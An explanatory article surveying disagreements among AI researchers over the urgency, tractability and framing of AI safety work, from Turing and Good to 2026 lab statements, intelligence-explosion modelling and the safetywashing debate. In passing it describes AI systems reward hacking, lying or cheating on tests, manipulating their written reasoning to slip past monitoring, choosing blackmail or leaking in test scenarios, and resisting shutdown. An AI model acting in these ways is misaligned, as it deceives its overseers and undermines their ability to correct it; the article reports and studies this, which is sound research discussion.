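# How AI Researchers Disagree About AI Safety Work: Its Urgency, Its Tractability and Its Framing

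## What researchers disagree about

AI safety research aims to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Most safety researchers study what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, attack models to find their faults, or train them to behave as their makers intend. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences, and the share they classed as safety research rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

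AI safety has grown as a field, but AI researchers inside and outside it disagree about its purpose. They argue over whether the work is urgent, whether it can succeed and which harms it should address. People often treat these questions as one, and so mistake a researcher who doubts that AI will wipe out humanity for an opponent of safety work in general.

### The basic terms

Researchers have never agreed on which harms AI safety covers. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) identifies several conceptions of the field. The broadest includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, such as a study of biased hiring software. Many people in the field say they accept something like this but in practice use a narrower conception, in which safety concerns the catastrophes that future systems might cause. Others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering,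 which finds and controls hazards in engineered systems, and this excludes philosophical arguments about superintelligence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the broadest conception, partly because the boundaries of a field affect which experts governments listen to.

The definition of safety also affects the paper counts. Silva and Oduro used a narrow definition (misalignment, misuse, loss of control, weapons) and counted about half as many safety papers as ethics papers over six years, 2,182 against 4,226. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, also included work on making models robust and explainable as safety, and got nearly equal numbers, 2,874 against 2,959. The two teams searched somewhat different sets of conferences, so the definition may not explain the whole difference.

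AI ethics research deals with harms such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation, usually in systems already in use. Silva and Oduro, for example, cite a health-care algorithm that referred Black patients too rarely. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, but the two communities disagree even about this term. Safety researchers, as Roytburg and Miller describe them, treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers ask whose values the system serves. A surveillance system that does exactly what a police force wants is aligned in the safety researchers' sense, but an ethics researcher might object to it for that very reason.

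An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Arguments that AI poses such a risk usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, but definitions vary. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has defined it as a system that can do nearly any cognitive task humans can, which is a higher standard if it includes tasks that only a few experts can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, arguing that human ability is a poor standard of generality. These differences affect timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level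 of ability, because two researchers who expect the same technical progress can still give different dates for AGI.

### Urgency, tractability and framing

Urgency depends on how much the world loses if the work happens later. A researcher can think safety research worthwhile without thinking it urgent. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of AI; AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni among the members. The chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was sceptical overall about a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The panellists still thought that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. In the later slides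 *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman summarised the panel's mood as in favour of careful study but with "no high urgency for immediate action".

Researchers can also consider the danger urgent but have little hope for the research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has become the standard example of pessimism about tractability, the extent to which more research effort would reduce the risk. MIRI worked for years on how to design AI with goals friendly to people. By 2023–2024 it had concluded that human extinction was the default result of further AI development, and turned towards governance and public communication.

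Disagreements about framing concern which harms, and whose interests, safety work is about. Silva and Oduro agree that the work is urgent, since they regard the harm that AI systems do to Black people as catastrophic and already under way. They object that the safety field classifies this harm as "bias" and reserves "catastrophe" for other things. In their view, that distinction depends on who is harmed and has little to do with how severe the harm is.

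The three answers are logically separate, but they influence one another. Someone concerned about discrimination by a working hiring system needs no forecast to call the problem urgent, whereas the urgency of losing control over machines that do not yet exist depends on when they might be built. Tractability also depends on the harm in question. Roytburg and Miller report engineers' complaint that calls for justice or inclusivity are hard to turn into changes in how anyone builds or trains a model, so doubts about whether the research can work apply to ethics too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, similarly trace the split between the two communities to differing views on the origins, scope, salience and tractability of AI risks.

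Four positions recur in the debate.

| Position | Is the work urgent? | Can it succeed? | What should it be about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research is urgent and can succeed | Yes | Yes, with enough effort and time | Severe harms from advanced AI, including existential risk |
| Technical research cannot succeed in time | The danger is urgent | No, not at the present pace of AI development | Existential risk above all |
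| Extreme risks are remote or manageable by ordinary engineering | No more than other engineering | Yes, as systems develop | Faults and misuse of systems that people can actually test |
| The existential framing diverts attention from present harms | Yes, for people whom AI already harms | Often, though through law and institutions as much as through models | Discrimination, surveillance, exploitation |

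The definition of urgency fits the second row poorly, because postponing technical research does little harm if that research cannot succeed in time. People in that row think it is urgent to stop or slow the development of AI, and they mostly favour political means of doing so.

### Who counts as an AI researcher

Claims about what "AI researchers" believe depend heavily on who counts as one. The largest group is people who publish at the main machine learning conferences, and most of them do not work on safety. Neither safety nor ethics was a substantial concern in more than nine in ten of the papers Silva and Oduro collected. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, argues that being skilled at building AI does not make someone an expert in its safety, just as a software developer may not know cybersecurity.

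Staff at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, see systems before the public does. Their careers, and often their money, also depend on those systems. Safety specialists work in those labs, in universities and at nonprofits, and a count of conference authors will miss some of them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted solely to AI safety, so they had to add preprints from the websites of 35 labs and individual researchers. Specialists know the arguments best, but many presumably chose the work because they already found the arguments persuasive.

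Another group, ethicists and social scientists, studies how AI affects the people companies and governments use it on. Some surveys of "AI experts" leave this group out, although it is not clearly separate from the engineers. About two thirds of the ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's collection appeared at mainstream machine learning and language-processing conferences.

These groups seldom write together. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of the co-authorship ties in their network were between researchers in the same camp. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh put 95.4% of 3,555 papers in a category they call "disengagement", which they describe as a deliberate refusal to take up the dispute. Their measure can't show that the refusal is deliberate, because a paper gets the lowest mark for engagement if it never mentions the other field, and an engineer writing about how to find faults in a model may have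 had no reason to mention it.

### From outside warnings to industry statements

The earliest warnings predate modern machine learning. In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how this might happen. He argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" (History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). MIRI, founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, took up Good's idea. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives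 the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion.

Mainstream AI researchers mostly did not join in the warnings about AI. Selman recalls that the 2008–2009 panel found these warnings, which came from outside the field, too alarmist. About five years later, the mood had changed among a good fraction of AI researchers. Selman attributes the change mainly to technical progress, as machines were starting to see and hear after half a century of research.

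In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico and then issued an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter called research on making AI robust and beneficial "both important and timely" and said there were concrete directions to pursue immediately, so signing it meant agreeing that the work was tractable and at least mildly urgent. Its framing was broad enough for almost anyone to accept, with a research programme that ran from computer security to economics, law and philosophy. The signatories included Yann LeCun, later one of the best-known sceptics about extinction risk from AI, as well as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for research grants, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

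A paper the next year did more to bring the subject into ordinary machine learning. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about "accidents", by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
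- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for an office free of visible mess, so it disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** It must learn to throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, though it can only occasionally ask people what belongs to them.
- **Safe exploration.** While trying out mopping strategies, it should not put a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

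None of these is trivial to fix. To protect the vase, a designer might penalise the robot for any change to the room since the start. The robot would then have a reason to resist changes that people make or that happen naturally. A better penalty might compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box.

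Amodei and colleagues held that people could discuss such problems without invoking superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative. They distinguished their experimental approach from the more philosophical work of what they called the "Futurist Community", including MIRI. A machine learning researcher could now work on safety without holding any view about extinction. They also listed fairness and privacy as neighbouring subjects that they supported but did not cover. Ten years later, Silva and Oduro objected to a version of that boundary.

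Extinction became central to the debate again on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dario Amodei and John Schulman, who had helped write *Concrete Problems*, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

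The list is good evidence that worry about extinction had reached the top of the field, but it is a poor guide to how common that worry was there, because nobody counted the people who declined to sign. The Center also used the word "scientist" loosely, listing Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, among the "AI Scientists" and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among "Other Notable Figures". The sentence proposed no remedy, so people who expected technical research to succeed could sign it alongside people who did not. Signing also did not commit anyone to neglecting present harms, which the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, wanted governments and industry to confront as well.

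On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let developers around the world pause together, the first frontier lab to do so explicitly, and disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

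## The view that safety research is urgent and can succeed

Many of the researchers who call for more safety work don't think that disaster is the likeliest outcome. They think that the risk is serious, that there is a deadline, and that research done before the deadline will help. They seldom set the argument out step by step, but it comes to five premises:

1. AI systems are becoming more capable quickly, and the pace may soon increase.
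2. Developers cannot yet verify how a capable system will behave in situations they have not tested.
3. Competition between companies and between countries discourages caution.
4. Safety research takes time, so people must do it before anyone builds the systems that need it.
5. Work on present models carries over, at least in part, to later ones.

Critics reject different parts of this argument. Researchers who think technical work cannot succeed in time mostly accept its premises about speed, verification and competition, but they deny that methods developed on present models will carry over to far more capable ones. Those who consider extreme risks remote doubt that progress is leading quickly to dangerous machines. They also expect engineers to fix faults as they build, so they see no need for a head start. Critics of the existential framing could accept all five premises. They object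 to the next step, weighing a hypothetical loss so heavily that the harm AI does to people today looks small beside it.

### How fast capability could rise

In September 2026 a group of 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), about what might happen if AI took over the work of improving AI. They use Good's term "intelligence explosion" for an AI-driven acceleration that fits years of advances into months or less. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Eric Horvitz, who co-chaired the AAAI panel that was sceptical about loss of control in 2009.

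The paper focuses on software because a company can use a better model for research almost at once, whereas new chips take years. Once AI systems match expert researchers, a company could run a great many of them. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, and they assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

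Twenty million researchers would not necessarily speed up progress for long, since ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. To model this, Chan and colleagues let A be the quality of AI software and assume that, with research fully automated, the workforce grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), where λ measures how much progress extra researchers bring and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Each improvement makes the next one come sooner if λ is larger than β, but progress slows if λ is smaller.

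Estimates from the history of three areas of AI research average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With those values, each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months, so progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

The five-week figure is uncertain. In two of the three research areas, the 90% range for the ratio of λ to β includes values below 1, which would mean no explosion. The historical data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They add that progress could be slowed because experiments need computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a single training run can last three months or more. They also give reasons why the estimates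 might be too low.

The argument for urgency requires only that AI capabilities grow faster than people learn to control them, not that there be an intelligence explosion. AI is already doing more of the work of AI research and development. Anthropic reported that the share of its own research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

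The possibility of an intelligence explosion has changed some minds. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that full automation of AI research could easily be several months to several years away. He added that the six months after full automation might bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

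### What developers cannot verify

The speed of AI development matters more because developers can't tell in advance what a new system will do. Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that this is because nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model applies what it learned in training to unfamiliar situations. He doubts that anyone will find one soon without help from more powerful AI. Developers therefore have to check by experiment whether their alignment methods work.

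OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer. In training, it rewards the result and tries never to reward or punish the written reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to leave a bad intention out of what it writes. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and to other AI systems, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve harder problems without writing any of it down. Pachocki's admission deserves more trust than his praise, in the same essay, for the alignment of OpenAI's latest model, because a chief scientist has little commercial reason to announce that a safety tool is becoming less reliable.

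Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, rejects much of current practice but has not given up on research. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* makes him sound like a pessimist, but the fuller account of the interview in InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) shows that he objects to the goal. He thinks it is impossible to build machines that know exactly what people want, and dangerous to fix an objective in advance and leave a powerful system to pursue it, as the story of King Midas illustrates. In his own research programme, the machine starts out unsure of what people want and learns it from them.

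Russell, Bengio and Hinton all want developers to show that a system is safe before they release it. All three signed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, which Russell described as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. The Decoder's *the ai pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* quoted Bengio as saying at the time that new systems should be "fundamentally incapable of harming people". By September 2026 he was telling the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms (BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026)).

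Hinton wants AI to go through something like the approval process for new drugs, in which independent assessors examine the developer's evidence. He thinks AI is too useful in science, medicine and education to stop, and that perhaps one or two years remain to prepare, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). His proposal depends on the assumption that research can eventually produce evidence of safety. If it can't, requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban, and Hinton's position is hard to distinguish from calls to halt development.

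### Competition and "Pacing the Frontier"

A company that doubted its own tools could wait, but a less careful rival might overtake it. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but he says that greatly accelerating this research is not the right choice for the field as a whole. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has described the same problem between countries and concluded that America must keep going. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", he said in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

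*Pacing the Frontier*, which lab employees published on 28 July 2026, asks Washington to back international work on technical and governance tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories write that the world lacks such tools today, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Nolan noted that they did not ask any company to slow down at that point.

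The number of signatories kept rising, so reported totals differ. The statement's site has listed 1,171. An unofficial copy from the first day, in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. The signatories on this copy include 533 people who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Google employs many times more people than Anthropic, so the list shows more about opinion inside Anthropic than across the industry. Only some of the employees listed are researchers. The list includes the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but also a recruiter and an account executive.

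The 70 comments in that copy show that people could sign without agreeing on much. Zachary Kenton, who leads a team at Google working on how people can oversee AI, comes closest to the view that research is urgent and can succeed: "Oversight is a tractable problem, but we need more research and time". Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet, but wants the option to slow down in case it becomes dangerous.

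Others signed despite doubts about slowing down. Danny Sawyer of Google expects any attempt to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, and would rather experts planned it than governments improvised it in a crisis. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worries that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI in a few hands. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its lead. Some comments are hardly about extinction, and mention labour markets, democratic institutions, discrimination and attacks on hospitals.

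The statement is therefore good evidence that many people inside the labs feel competitive pressure and worry about where it leads, but weaker evidence that they expect technical research to work. A signatory might want more time because they think oversight is a tractable problem, or because they think nobody knows how to solve it.

### Research before the systems that need it

Safety researchers argue that they need to start early because they can't produce results on demand. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in his comment that safety teams already have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks, and will eventually face "problems we need more time to solve". Pachocki describes OpenAI's newest model as the first to benefit from alignment advances the company had long been working on. Self-improving AI could shorten the time available. Ord (2026), in *The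 Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns that it may speed up capabilities relative to both safety research and a company's ability to deliberate about what it is doing.

But AI might speed up safety research too, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. In that case it could make sense to wait and let better systems do the work. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano's hope is roughly that AI systems will work out how to align a superintelligence during the intelligence explosion. OpenAI likewise plans to build an automated researcher and work with it on alignment. Earlier work is still needed, because somebody has to decide whether to trust what the automated researcher produces. If it were misaligned, it could supply a flawed method that looked sound. People would need reliable ways to check the system before handing over the job, and Pachocki's account of OpenAI's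 monitoring suggests that developers lack them.

The premise that work carries over has the least support, even among people who rely on it. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, recalls that nobody could be sure in advance that language models would stay aligned under heavier reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Several early models trained this way lied or cheated on tests. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) nonetheless judges that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". He adds in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that a solvable problem still takes work. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly argues that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes.

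The methods that make current models behave well may not keep working. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal Anthropic document, describes most current models as "pretty well aligned" but still reaches the conclusion in its title. Christiano expects that grading models' work better and fixing the ways they cheat will help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

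Some safety research also can't start early, because researchers need the systems they study to exist first. Nobody could have developed the technique of reading a model's reasoning on the systems of 2015, because developers had not yet built models that reason in writing. Pachocki says that concrete progress on alignment has generally been closely tied to progress in AI itself. The need to wait leaves a short interval between the arrival of a model that researchers can learn from and the arrival of a dangerous one. Several signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" want to be able to lengthen that interval.

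### A small chance of a very large loss

Someone who is unsure about all this can still argue for the research by calculating its expected value. The expected loss it prevents is the probability of a catastrophe times the size of the loss times the share of the risk that the research would remove.

If there is a 1% chance that AI kills all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, and a research programme would remove one hundredth of that risk, the programme saves 800,000 lives in expectation (0.01 × 0.01 × 8 billion). If it costs $10 billion, that is $12,500 per life. Counting future generations would make the expected number of lives saved far larger. The programme is good value even though it will probably make no difference, since there is a 99% chance that there is no catastrophe to prevent.

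The obvious objection is that the numbers are made up. If the probability is 1 in 100,000 and the share removed is 1 in 1,000, the same programme saves 80 lives in expectation, at $125 million each. A reader can't tell from the arithmetic which figures to use. Also, if the loss is large enough, any probability above zero will justify any expense. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imagined unarmed mugger who promises an astronomical reward to anyone who hands over their wallet. However unlikely the mugger is to keep the promise, a big enough reward makes handing over the wallet the better choice in expectation.

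People who think the work is urgent can reply that their probabilities aren't tiny. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. In September 2026 Christiano estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three. He gave these numbers to convey how big he thinks the problem is, and said he had no model that could produce "precise or stable estimates". In November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), though the two figures may not rest on the same assumptions. An estimate that can more than double in ten weeks is a poor measurement, but it can still be good enough for the decision, since the programme in the example is worth funding at either 4% or 10%. A critic who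 wants to reject the conclusion on these grounds has to dispute the estimates of AI risk rather than the arithmetic, and argue that the real probability is hundreds or thousands of times lower.

This reply doesn't support the other invented number, the share of the risk that research would remove. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, says that risk is "very elastic to how much people try", and thinks that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7%. But that figure depends on international coordination as well as heavy investment in safety work, so it doesn't show how much the research would achieve alone. The share could even be negative, because research that makes AI more useful can also bring dangerous systems closer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is one of Pachocki's main examples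 of progress in alignment, and it was also key to training the first AI assistants. If the programme in the example raised the risk by one hundredth, it would cause 800,000 deaths in expectation.

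## The view that technical research cannot succeed in time

Some of the people most afraid of AI think technical research would remove almost none of the risk if development continues at its present pace. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they predict that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, will kill everyone on Earth if any company or country builds it with anything like current methods. They want governments to stop development before anyone does.

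### Goals that nobody chose

Researchers who hold this view argue that many different goals could produce the same good score in training. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model, a little at a time, until its answers score well, but developers don't write the model's goals into it. A model whose goal was to help people and a model whose goal was only to get their approval would behave alike as long as helping was the best way to get approval. Their behavior would differ once the second model found an easier way to get it.

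Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, which left people with a taste for sweetness. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. Someone who knew only what evolution had selected for would not have predicted that. A superintelligence with similarly accidental goals could endanger people without hating them, because it would have uses for energy and materials that people also need, and a reason to stop them from switching it off.

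Engineers usually deal with ignorance of this kind by trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is more like a space probe, which nobody can bring back for repairs after launch. Developers can test a system that is too weak to take over, but they need to know how a system will behave when it is strong enough, and they can't safely test that. Even a method that worked once could fail on a later generation of such systems. If a hypothetical method had a 95% chance of controlling each new generation, and the chances were independent, the probability of it controlling ten in a row would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

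The claim about training has evidence behind it, since several models have cheated on tests even though their developers did not want them to. The rest of the argument is less secure. Developers can inspect a model and change their methods after noticing a problem, if imperfectly, which natural selection could not do with brains. Yudkowsky and Soares also discount the good behaviour of present models, because a system too weak to gain anything by misbehaving might behave well whatever its goals. This is a fair point, but it means that very little observed in advance could count against their conclusion, so their near-certainty has to rest on the reasoning alone.

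They propose an international treaty with a very low threshold, under which nobody could own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. The treaty would also stop researchers from publishing more efficient training methods, because these would let a small cluster of chips do what once took a large one. They set no date for resuming AI development, and put more hope in enhancing human intelligence so that cleverer people could take on the problem.

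### A decade instead of a year

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks research could succeed given more time. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario, the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

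Under the plan, several companies in several countries would build more capable systems slowly, instead of racing in secret as they do now. Axios' *First look* reports that Kokotajlo wants them to disclose everything except the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can check their work. His co-author Thomas Larsen wants the final stretch of development to take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year". Semafor called the proposal a temporary pause on frontier research, but in the scenario AI keeps changing the world throughout, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work.

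Both groups think that technical research will not succeed in time on its present schedule. They disagree about whether smaller steps in capability would help. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, a safety method that is starting to fail might do so in small ways first, which people could notice and survive. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers must still go at some point from AI that could not take over to AI that could, however slowly they get there. Extra years also help little if a model learns to hide its failures before they become serious.

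The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* leaves open whether technical research can succeed in time. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably". Researchers could sign it whether they expect that consensus within ten years or never. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted only six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI among the signatories, and no leader of any of the three. Peng Zhang, the chief executive of the Chinese lab z.AI, had signed. Hundreds of Anthropic employees later signed "Pacing the Frontier", which does not call for a prohibition.

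### When safety work might make things worse

Some critics go further and argue that safety work can add to the danger, either by making AI more useful or by reassuring governments and the public when they ought to be worried.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named the second charge and proposed a way to test it. "Safetywashing" means presenting an improvement in a model's general ability as an advance in safety. To find out how easily this could happen, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put the tests on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests that best separates the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.

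They then ranked the models by capability and by score on each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates that strongly with capability is hard to tell apart from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treated anything under 40% as low. In every row below, a higher benchmark score means a safer model.

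| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (researchers use it in oversight experiments) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
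| TAP jailbreaks | Resists attacks written by another model | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with model capability. A company could therefore report better safety scores by training a larger model, without changing its safety methods. Ren and colleagues blamed public relations, grant applications written to appeal to safety funders, and a habit of counting whatever safety teams publish as safety research.

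The finding is more about measurements than about the research itself. If a desirable property does improve as models grow, researchers can move on to problems that persist, as Ren and colleagues recommend. The result for oversight is also weaker than it looks, because they measured how well models answer QuALITY's questions, whereas an oversight experiment would test whether a person or a weaker model can supervise the answers. They also don't think safety research is hopeless. They want benchmarks that separate safety from ability, and they object to long chains of verbal argument about how deep learning will behave. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on such an argument.

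Later studies suggest that more capable models are not always better behaved. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by asking a model what it believes and then pressing it to say something else. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power knew more facts but were, if anything, less honest (the correlation between computing power and honesty was about −60%). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Several reported that more capable models misbehaved more or were easier to attack, though Li and colleagues did not check those results.

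Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran such tests on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models with more knowledge completed more tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when they added more models, so it may not hold generally. Models with similar knowledge also differed in safety between developers, which would be surprising if safety scores only measured capability.

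A good benchmark score can also mean very little. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues tested, asks a model to say whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Its main measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of two numbers: the share of unsafe records the model catches and the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models in the study.

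*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that safety benchmarks supposedly measuring the same thing often agreed only weakly. Two years earlier, Ren and colleagues had warned that one version of BBQ, a test of social bias, mostly measured question-answering ability, and that Google DeepMind was reporting it as a safety result. The problem persisted in the 2026 study, which found that BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias, and that it was often the only bias result in commercial model releases. Developers can still choose a flattering score, but the newer study does not support the idea that safety scores in general mainly measure capability.

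### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

Critics have made the charge of false reassurance most forcefully against Anthropic. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. According to the statement, Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and uses "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, had worked on the safetywashing study. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center also objected that in February Anthropic had removed its unilateral pause commitments from its safety policy.

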